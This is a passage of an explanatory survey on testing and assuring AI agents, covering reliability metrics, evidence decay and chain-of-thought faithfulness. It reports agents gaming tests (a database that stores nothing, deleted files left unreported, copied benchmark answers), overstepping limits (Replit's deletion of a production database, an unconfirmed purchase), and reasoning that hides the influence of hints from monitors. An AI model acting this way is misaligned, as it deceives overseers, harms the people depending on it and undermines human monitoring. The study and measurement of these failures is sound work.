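Testers usually replace the outside world with something stable and controllable. For the receipts agent, they might build a stand-in for the accounting system that accepts any number of requests. If the real system refuses requests after the first hundred in a minute, the agent has to decide what to do with a half-submitted batch, a situation the tests never covered.

Engineers who build cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, have long dealt with unpredictable surroundings. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines without satellite positioning. If it loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land safely. Its developers combined hazard analysis, laboratory experiments and a simulator that models mine settings and human obstacles. Another team worked on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes through currents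 its designers cannot fully predict. According to the workshop report, many of the problems it discusses also affect conventional systems, but they are more pressing when a system makes decisions with little human oversight.

ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, addresses part of this problem. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a shadow for an obstacle and brake hard on a motorway, even though its camera, computer and brakes all work as designed. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown, and hazardous or not. They improve the function or restrict its use to deal with the known hazards, and search for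 unknown ones through simulation and road testing until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

This is a serious objection to the claim that conventional assurance covers only broken parts and faulty code. A model that misreads an unusual receipt has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, but its developers could search for the conditions that cause misreadings, much as a car maker searches for misleading shadows.

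That search needs boundaries, which the operational design domain provides. An automated car's domain might be motorways, in daylight and dry weather, below a certain speed. The car can often detect that it is about to leave the domain and hand control back or stop. The harness of the receipts agent can likewise check a claim's company, language and amount, but those checks barely limit what a receipt may contain. A receipt in a claim that passes them could include a partial refund, a handwritten correction or an instruction aimed at the agent. An agent's domain is therefore easy to write down but may do little to narrow the range of inputs the agent will receive. Developers can narrow the domain further, for example by accepting only electronic receipts from approved vendors, but this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

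### Time

A conventional test result is supposed to remain valid until somebody changes the program. An agent's test results can stop being valid without such a change, which Mirto and colleagues call evidence decay. In their example, an agent that plans rehabilitation sessions becomes less reliable after the hospital changes its codes for therapy slots, but it could still pass all its release tests because they use the old codes.

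Ordinary programs also go out of date. Krentsel and colleagues mention a program for a graphics processor that runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. Software engineers conventionally handle such cases through change control, which means retesting when something relevant changes. This works if somebody notices the change. An agent with persistent memory, however, can change through use alone. If the receipts agent infers from one conversation that a certain manager approves all hotel overspends, and stores that conclusion, its later decisions may change even though its version number does not. Two copies of the same release may behave differently after six months in different departments.

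### What is new about agents

Mirto and colleagues accept that several of the limitations they describe are old, but argue that agents have three properties that are new, or at least make the old problems much worse.

An agent can write any message or command, so nobody can list the acceptable sequences of actions in advance. Its interface with tools also includes natural language, which has no formal contract. A conventional program sends an accounting system a fixed set of fields. An agent also relies on a description of the tool in ordinary English, so if the vendor changes "submits a claim" to "submits or amends a claim", the agent may start using the tool differently even though the fields are the same. Finally, an agent's memory makes its behaviour depend on its history, so changes accumulate within a single deployment.

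Developers can partly control an agent's actions and memory. Limiting the receipts agent to a few tool calls and wiping its memory after each claim would bring it closer to software that conventional methods handle well. Developers have less control over language, because the reason to use a language model is to interpret loosely worded requests and documents. The lack of a formal contract is therefore probably the hardest of the three differences to remove. Mirto and colleagues link the open-ended actions and informal interfaces mainly to determinacy and specification, and memory to time. They think cyber-physical systems largely share the environment mismatch.

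### The study behind the argument

The argument appears in a systematic mapping study, a type of review that classifies and counts publications without combining their results. Mirto and colleagues searched five databases for work published between January 2019 and March 2026. They found 4,767 unique records, added 49 candidates from citations and other sources, and kept 262 papers. They classified each paper by the aspect of validation it mainly addressed.

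| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on tasks | 105 |
| Safety and security | 61 |
| Interaction between several agents | 47 |
| Evidence for regulators | 35 |
| Validity over time | 14 |

Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contributed a benchmark (a set of scored tasks), and none contributed an assurance case. Across the collection, 175 papers used simulated environments and 54 used real ones. Seven of the 53 papers published before 2025 focused mainly on validity over time, as did seven of the 209 published since. So researchers have been producing many more ways to score agents, but have done little work on how long a score remains valid.

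A single reviewer screened all the records, and nobody checked a sample of the rejected ones, so the effect of that reviewer's judgement is unknown. A second reviewer independently classified the 262 included papers and agreed with the first on 226. Without the papers found only in IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, the share of papers on evidence for regulators falls from 13.4% to 3.9%, but behaviour remains the largest category.

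Mirto and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. Their counts show where researchers have published, but the 105 papers on behaviour could still be weak evidence about it. The five mismatches are the reviewers' own synthesis and do not follow from the counts, so they depend on the reasoning and examples offered for them.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Agents can also fail in ways that make test results look better. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test without storing the values. Nobody had written down storage as a requirement, and the test values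 followed a predictable pattern, so the new code could regenerate them when asked.

Conventional software can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. People designed that deception, whereas an agent can find a way to cheat that none of its developers intended.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting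 the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by sampling error. Small differences are less reliable, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose, and an agent filing expense claims might have more or fewer opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Faisal notes that the company pays for the public tests itself but also sells private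 evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating undermines the arithmetic of failure-free testing. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p*, and the checks catch only a fraction *d* of its failures. The probability of a visible failure is then *pd*. A clean series of *n* trials bounds that product at about 3/*n*, so the bound on the real failure rate is

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

If the checks catch half of all failures, 300 clean trials support a bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. If they catch a tenth, the bound is 10%. For a cheat that always gets past the checks, *d*, the fraction of failures caught, is zero, and no number of clean trials is enough to bound how often it happens.

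In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) kept some tests hidden from agents solving programming problems, where the agents could cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. The hidden tests improved detection only minimally, while an AI judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases. Efroni warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds detectable loopholes into the tasks so that software can tell when an agent uses one. This gives a dependable count for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

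An agent that behaves well when tested alone may not do so in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including kinds of agent that rarely cheated alone. This supports the decomposition mismatch better than the clinical example does, because the experiments showed that an agent's individual behaviour did not predict its behaviour in the group.

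### Which methods keep their force

Mirto and colleagues want to keep conventional methods and apply each one where its assumptions still hold, which is mostly in the harness and at the boundaries between the agent and its tools. Code coverage, for example, is informative about the harness, where decisions appear as lines of code. But a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical values, and a few tests can run every line of the program that multiplies them while exercising very little of what the model can do.

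End-to-end trials are still useful for testing the agent as a whole, particularly if its developers limit its domain, fix its version and reset its memory between tasks. The trials can then support a modest claim about how often the agent fails under those conditions, to the extent that the checks detect its failures.

| Conventional method | Where it keeps its force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
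| Unit tests and code coverage | Harness code, tool wrappers and input checks | Whether the model chooses a suitable action |
| Interface tests | Data formats and permissions at each tool | Whether the agent understands the tool's purpose |
| Hazard analysis | Particular tool calls and handovers to people | Harmful sequences that the analysts did not foresee |
| Fault injection | Tool responses and messages between agents | Which part caused a failure that spread |
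| Formal proof | Exact rules in the harness, such as an approval check | Whether the rule captures what people want |
| Configuration control | Versions of the model, harness and tool definitions | Changes through memory or outside services |
| Scenario search, as in ISO 21448 | The whole agent, within a narrow operational design domain | Hazards in kinds of input that nobody tried |
| Failure-free trials | The whole agent, with a fixed version and fresh memory | Rare failures, and cheating that the checks miss |

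## Reliability, and how it differs from capability

Suppose two AI agents each file 60% of expense claims correctly. The first gets every domestic claim right and every foreign claim wrong, while the second succeeds or fails more or less at random. They are equally capable by the usual measure, average success rate. But a company could use the first agent by sending foreign claims to a clerk, whereas a clerk would have to check everything the second agent did.

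*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts that average performance leaves out: consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes with changed conditions), predictability (whether it gives warning of its failures) and safety (whether it keeps the damage small). The Princeton researchers released a preprint in February and presented a corrected version at the machine learning conference ICML that year.

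Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so people disagree about what counts as a failure. Nobody can list all the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will encounter, so there is no fixed set of demands for calculating a failure rate. A narrow operational design domain would remove some of this difficulty, but the researchers wanted measurements that work for general agents, and they offer twelve as a working substitute.

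### Counting repeated successes

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the probability of five successes in a row is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts and files the same routine claim every working day would complete a five-day week without a mistake only 59% of the time. The same agent scores 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, if evaluators allow five attempts at each task and count the task as solved when any attempt succeeds. Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all *k* do.

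The 59% figure holds only if every kind of claim has the same chance of success. If the agent always handles nine kinds of claim and always fails on the tenth, repeating a claim doesn't change the result, and pass^5 is 90%. An average of 90% is compatible with any pass^5 from 59% to 90%, so evaluators have to run each task several times to find out where in that range an agent falls.

How much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an inconsistent agent is merely annoying when someone reviews its suggestions. But if an agent issues refunds unattended, its failures affect customers directly.

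### Where the four parts come from

The four parts are based on a survey of industries in which failures can kill people.

| Part | Question about the agent | Related practice |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Deterministic flight software; mandatory response times for computers in nuclear reactors |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Tests of aircraft equipment under vibration and extreme temperatures; the search for misleading conditions in cars under ISO 21448 |
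| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear risk assessment, which models thousands of ways a reactor could fail |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours |

The match is weakest for predictability. Nuclear engineers predict a reactor's failures from their knowledge of its parts, while the agent metric relies on the agent's own estimate of whether it succeeded. "Safety" here covers only the harm an agent does while carrying out legitimate tasks and not, for example, whether it would help a criminal.

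### How the scores work

Every score runs from 0 to 1. To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and record *q*, the share of runs that succeed. The score for that task is

(2*q* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, including if every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Here are the two expense agents again, with five claims and five runs of each:

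| Agent | Successes out of five, claim by claim | Average success | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic specialist | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 60% | 1 |
| Erratic agent | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.04 |

For the erratic agent, *q* is 0.6 on every claim, which gives (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04.

The preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave every task with mixed results the same score. It divided the sample variance of the results by *q*(1 − *q*) and subtracted the ratio from 1. For pass-or-fail results from *K* runs, the sample variance equals *q*(1 − *q*) × *K*/(*K* − 1), so with five runs, any mix of successes and failures gives a ratio of 5/4 and a score of −1/4. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, which sets out the original calculations, the researchers then raised negative scores to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score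 as one that succeeded three times, and the preprint's "outcome consistency" was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers spotted the mistake. Under the formula in the ICML version, four successes out of five score 0.36.

The corrected formula still gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. An agent whose success depended on a fair coin would score 0.2 on average over five runs, because some sets of five tosses are lopsided by chance. The score also depends on capability, although Rabanser and colleagues intended it not to. An agent with 90% average success can't score below 0.64, and an agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1.

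Two more consistency scores compare the agent's trajectories. One compares how often the agent uses each type of action, and the other compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. A fourth score measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs.

Each robustness score is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9.

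For predictability, the agent states its confidence in each result. Calibration measures whether the stated confidence matches the success rate, so that an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures how often a task that succeeded received higher confidence than one that failed, and guessing gives 0.5. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on everything has perfect calibration, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. The Brier score combines both qualities. If *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

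1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. But the safety score is also an average, so an agent that caused the worst possible harm in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99. The number of severe violations is more informative than this score.

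### What the experiment found

The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with faults injected into tool calls with probability 0.2. The preprint covers 14 models, and the ICML version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

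Over those two years, accuracy climbed steadily while the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. This comparison needs care because the two scales have no common unit. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, the 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. The least accurate agent still scores 0.92 for robustness, because robustness measures only whether an agent performs worse when conditions change. The overall reliability score therefore had less room to rise than accuracy did, and the scores for its separate parts are more useful.

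Outcome consistency was low, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Their use of time and computing also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. For outcome consistency, the formula probably explains part of the result, because an agent scores well if it repeatedly fails the same task. The dashboard's least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, compared with 0.71 for one that succeeds on 71% of tasks. Repeated failure doesn't explain the result for the order of actions, because the researchers compared only successful runs.

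Most agents coped well with tool faults and altered formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, even though it preserved their meaning and changed only details such as spelling, abbreviations and punctuation. This is probably because a slight misreading can lead a GAIA agent to run a different web search, whereas an airline agent has only a few actions to choose from.

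Calibration improved in newer models, and Claude models did best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at picking out the tasks they had got right. The combined predictability score makes agents look better at this than they are. One agent on the dashboard succeeds on 79% of tasks and scores 0.80. It would have scored 0.79 by claiming certainty every time, and 0.83 by reporting 79% confidence every time.

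Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### How demanding the tests were

The fault test was milder than a probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published procedure, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees any error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls on which an agent sees a fault is therefore

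0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02

In a run of 20 calls, an agent has only about a one-in-three chance of encountering a fault, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that agents would cope with a real outage. The researchers also left out deliberate attacks, so the robustness scores provide no evidence about prompt injection.

The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which read the trajectories and judged whether an agent had broken a rule and how serious the error was. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may be an unreliable judge and call for human checks. Their formula for converting its grades also understates some harms. GPT-4o was instructed to rate the exposure of personal data as a high-severity error, at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but the formula treats that range as medium and gives it half weight.

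Self-reported confidence is practical because most users of commercial models have no access to the internal signals that might work better. However, the researchers asked for it only after the agent had finished. A company could use it to decide which draft claims a clerk should review, but it would come too late to stop a payment.

The agents could also have cheated on GAIA. After the preprint, the team audited its test software and found that agents had access to a directory containing the correct answers and that file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents had gone directly to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers closed all three routes for the final version, which is a good reason to prefer it to the preprint.

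Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial into regular use. This is sensible if an organisation measures the scores on its own tasks. General scores may not carry over to those tasks, since they can differ even between benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on another.

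### Newer models on easy questions

The newest models on the dashboard date from spring 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them newer than those, on 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered without tools, so the results describe models, not complete agents.

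The questions come in families of four close variants, and the Google researchers put each question to each model six times. From the results they estimated the probability that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. This standard is harsh even for a model that answers a question correctly in five runs out of six. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs leave out the failed run, so the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly four times is one in three.

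| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, a 97.8% success rate would give it about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the other half came from variation between runs.

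On the easy questions, capability and reliability went together. Ranking the 18 models by single tries gives almost the same order as ranking them by 16 tries. A buyer who knew only the single-try figures could therefore have picked the more reliable model, but would have badly overestimated its reliability. These results bear on an objection that Rabanser and colleagues discuss, that capable enough models will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They accept this for a model that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that point.

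Small models did much worse than large ones on this exam. That doesn't contradict the Princeton finding about their consistency, because a model earns no credit on pass^k for failing the same way every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to everyday requests. They also didn't measure how often a person would get all 16 right. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, so they too would probably make a mistake somewhere in 16 tries. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. These errors are still relevant to agents, because an agent that reads photographs of receipts depends on image reading at the start of every claim.

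### Whether the scores would have predicted two incidents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, the live data behind a working application, despite instructions not to. Earlier that year, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, without getting his confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that systematic testing with their metrics could have identified both weaknesses before release.

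This is plausible for Operator. One rule in the researchers' τ-bench tests forbids an agent to cancel or change a booking unless the customer has asked for or agreed to it, and a tester could easily write the same rule for purchases. The researchers also suggest that comparing trajectories would have revealed the problem, but this is less convincing because an agent that never asked for confirmation would look perfectly consistent. The comparison also covers only successful runs, so it would exclude an unwanted purchase if testers marked it as a failure.

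The Replit case is harder. The researchers point to their severity score and to tests that reword the instruction not to delete the database. But the severity score covers only violations that occur during testing, and neither benchmark puts an agent in charge of a live software project. Testers would have had to give the agent the instruction and a realistic copy of such a project, then run it enough times to see it disobey the instruction. If it did so once in 1,000 runs, a test the size of the τ-bench one (26 tasks, five runs each) would have had about a 12% chance of catching it. By the 3/*n* rule, 130 clean runs would support an upper bound of only about 2% on the failure rate. A permission check in the harness would have been a better safeguard against such a destructive action than a good score.

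## Explainability and the record of what an agent did

If an agent deletes a live database, its owner will want to know which command removed the data, who gave the agent access, and why the agent disregarded its instructions. Explainability is the principle of building agents so that people can answer such questions. A good log can show what happened and who allowed it, but it is harder to establish why the agent acted as it did, because its own explanation may be wrong.

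Several related terms overlap in everyday use. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by members of the group that drafted the IEEE transparency standard, defines transparency as the honest transfer of information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits the recipient. In the standard, "explainability" means the part of transparency that non-experts can use, but the design principle covers experts too. Interpretability is how well people can understand the workings of the model itself. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the steps and inputs that led to it. Accountability is a relationship in which one party must justify its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences.

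An expense agent with a complete log is traceable, even if nobody can say why it rejected a particular receipt. An agent can also explain every rejection clearly even if no one at the company is accountable for its mistakes.

### Who needs an explanation

A user needs to predict what the agent will do and decide how far to rely on it. *IEEE P7001* gives the example of a care robot that can answer "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, "what would you do if I fell down?" An operator, who runs the agent for an organisation, needs to spot faults and trace them to a cause they can fix, such as a changed prompt. An investigator needs the sequence of events before an accident. An affected person, such as an employee whose claim the agent rejected, needs enough detail to contest the decision.

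An explanation that is enough for one of these people may not be enough for another. An employee who is told "Your hotel cost more than the nightly cap" knows what to dispute. An investigator also needs to know what figure the agent used for the cap, and whether it came from the current policy or from a memory the agent stored last year.

### The log of actions and tool calls

A log can show that the agent read a certain file at 14:22, received a certain reply and then submitted a claim for €180. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence available, because the harness writes the log and doesn't depend on the model to describe its own behaviour.

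A log can still be incomplete. Khare, writing about a recording tool called AgentTrace, points out that a recorder captures only the events that reach it. If an agent's tool calls pass through the recorder but its web browsing does not, the log will look complete but omit everything the agent did in the browser.

Accurate log entries can also mislead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code, because they trusted the data. The log would record the call as successful.

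A log also shows the order of events but not which of them mattered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being valid evidence for it. Similarly, the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that in early investigations of driverless cars, the cars' simple event recorders showed what went wrong but not why.

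### The agent's stated reasoning

The obvious way to learn why an agent acted as it did is to read its reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the decision.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of two reasoning models' explanations. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science) and added six types of hint that pointed to a particular answer, including an expert's supposed opinion and an apparent answer key. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful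 explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones. In a separate training experiment, models learned to exploit hints for reward and mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The five worded hints influenced the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not strongly related to model size.

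| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

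The models were more likely to mention a hint that involved breaking rules than one that applied social pressure. This is a concern for office use, where an agent will encounter senior colleagues' opinions far more often than improperly obtained answers.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly and used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second automatic judging method put the overall rate at 82.6% for the same 10,276 cases. Some of the switches may also have been due to chance. Moving the suggested answer to first place, with no worded hint, produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were also due to chance, the model had no hint to acknowledge in those cases, and the true rate for that row would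 be about 50%.

Final answers may be even less informative than the reasoning. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An investigator who can read the reasoning is therefore much better placed than a user who sees only the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmarks too, which suggests that the problem isn't just an artefact of the hints planted in the experiments above. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still weren't entirely faithful.

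Multiple-choice questions also differ from the work of an agent, which has to act on its conclusions. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and checked separately whether each action matched the stated decision and whether that decision followed from the stated reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5's action differed from its stated decision in only 0.7% of cases. When a simple program extracted the decision from free text, the apparent mismatch rose to 26%, mostly because the program mistook options the model had considered and rejected for its decision.

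The model was less reliable at acting on its reasoning. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the price of staying in at 16.7% of the pot. It restated its rule, which required a raise whenever the chance exceeded the price by more than five percentage points, but then only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Wang found 218 such misapplications among the 653 mistakes that could be fully analysed, and all but one were too cautious. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Misapplications made up 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's analysable mistakes, compared with a third of Haiku's.

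Developers can use Wang's method wherever there is a definite rule to check against, as there is in poker but not in an instruction like "escalate appropriately." If an expense agent writes the amount, the cap, the rule and its decision in labelled fields, a short program can check whether the decision follows from the other three. The program can't detect whether something outside those fields also influenced the model.

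Imperfect reasoning traces remain useful for monitoring, as Baker and colleagues argue in work that Young cites. An agent that writes "I'll edit the test file so the check passes" has given its overseers good grounds to stop it. Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose an improper influence drives one decision in ten, and the agent admits such an influence 25% of the time and never admits one falsely. If the reasoning mentions nothing improper, the probability that an influence was at work is still

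(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077

The clean trace lowers the probability that the agent was influenced from 10% to 7.7%. With an admission rate of 90%, that probability would fall to about 1%. The value of a clean trace therefore depends on the admission rate, which developers have to measure for their own model and the influences they expect.

### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works, instead of relying on its words. They often use a probe, a small program trained to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from those numbers.

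*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. The models kept writing as if they were still deciding after they had settled on an answer. On hard science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on the harder set, with similar accuracy. Moments of apparent doubt or sudden insight occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe also found a large shift, so parts of the written reasoning did reflect changes inside the model.

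A probe can show when information is present in a model, but on its own it doesn't show that the model used the information. It also detects only what it was trained to detect. A probe for a multiple-choice answer would not reveal that a manager's remark had influenced an expense decision. Companies that rent a commercial model usually can't see its activations, so for now internal measurement is mainly a tool for developers and researchers, who also want to use it to look for hidden objectives.

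### Why requirements traceability does not carry over

Investigators can usually work out why conventional software acted as it did from its logs, code and tracing records. Suppose a thrust reverser opened in flight, and the flight recorder shows that the pilot had selected reverse, the landing gear carried no weight and the wheels were not turning. An investigator can read the line of code that made the decision, use the tracing records to find the requirement behind it, and see that the code has "or" where the requirement calls for "and".

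A trained model has no equivalent of that line. Training adjusts billions of numerical values together until the model does well on its training data, and no one adds a value to satisfy a particular requirement. A behaviour such as rejecting duplicate receipts depends on many values, each of which also contributes to other behaviours. An investigator can inspect all of them without finding a reason for the behaviour. The drafters of the IEEE standard raised the open question of whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part and still not understand what the whole does.

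AI agents weaken backward tracing most, which is the check that finds code that isn't tied to any requirement. The model in an expense agent can also write poems and computer programs, and its developers can't find and remove the parameters responsible for those abilities as they would an unwanted function.

Developers can still trace requirements forward to the harness rules, prompts, tool permissions and test cases that address them. This is ordinary traceability for the harness. Developers can also use it to confirm that someone tested a model behaviour, but not to identify what inside the model produces that behaviour.

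### What the principle requires in practice

Since nobody can read the reason off the model, developers have to preserve everything an investigator would need to reconstruct and test a decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a log should capture, and *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that also identifies the versions in use. Together they suggest a record like this for each submission by the expense agent:

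- the user's request, and the step in the agent's plan that the call served
- the tool's inputs and outputs, with sensitive details removed
- the versions of the model, the agent software and the policy
- the permission used, and the chain of people and agents who had passed it on at the time of the call
- the rule that allowed or blocked the call, and any human approval
- the earlier documents or results from which the agent took its figures

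The prompt needs a version number too, because changing a sentence in it can alter the agent's behaviour as much as changing a line of code. The record of delegated authority has to describe that authority as it stood at the time of the call, since an employee may have changed jobs by the time anyone investigates. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) treats "under whose authority" as separate from whether a record is authentic. An authentic log can show an agent acting on a permission that nobody should have given it.

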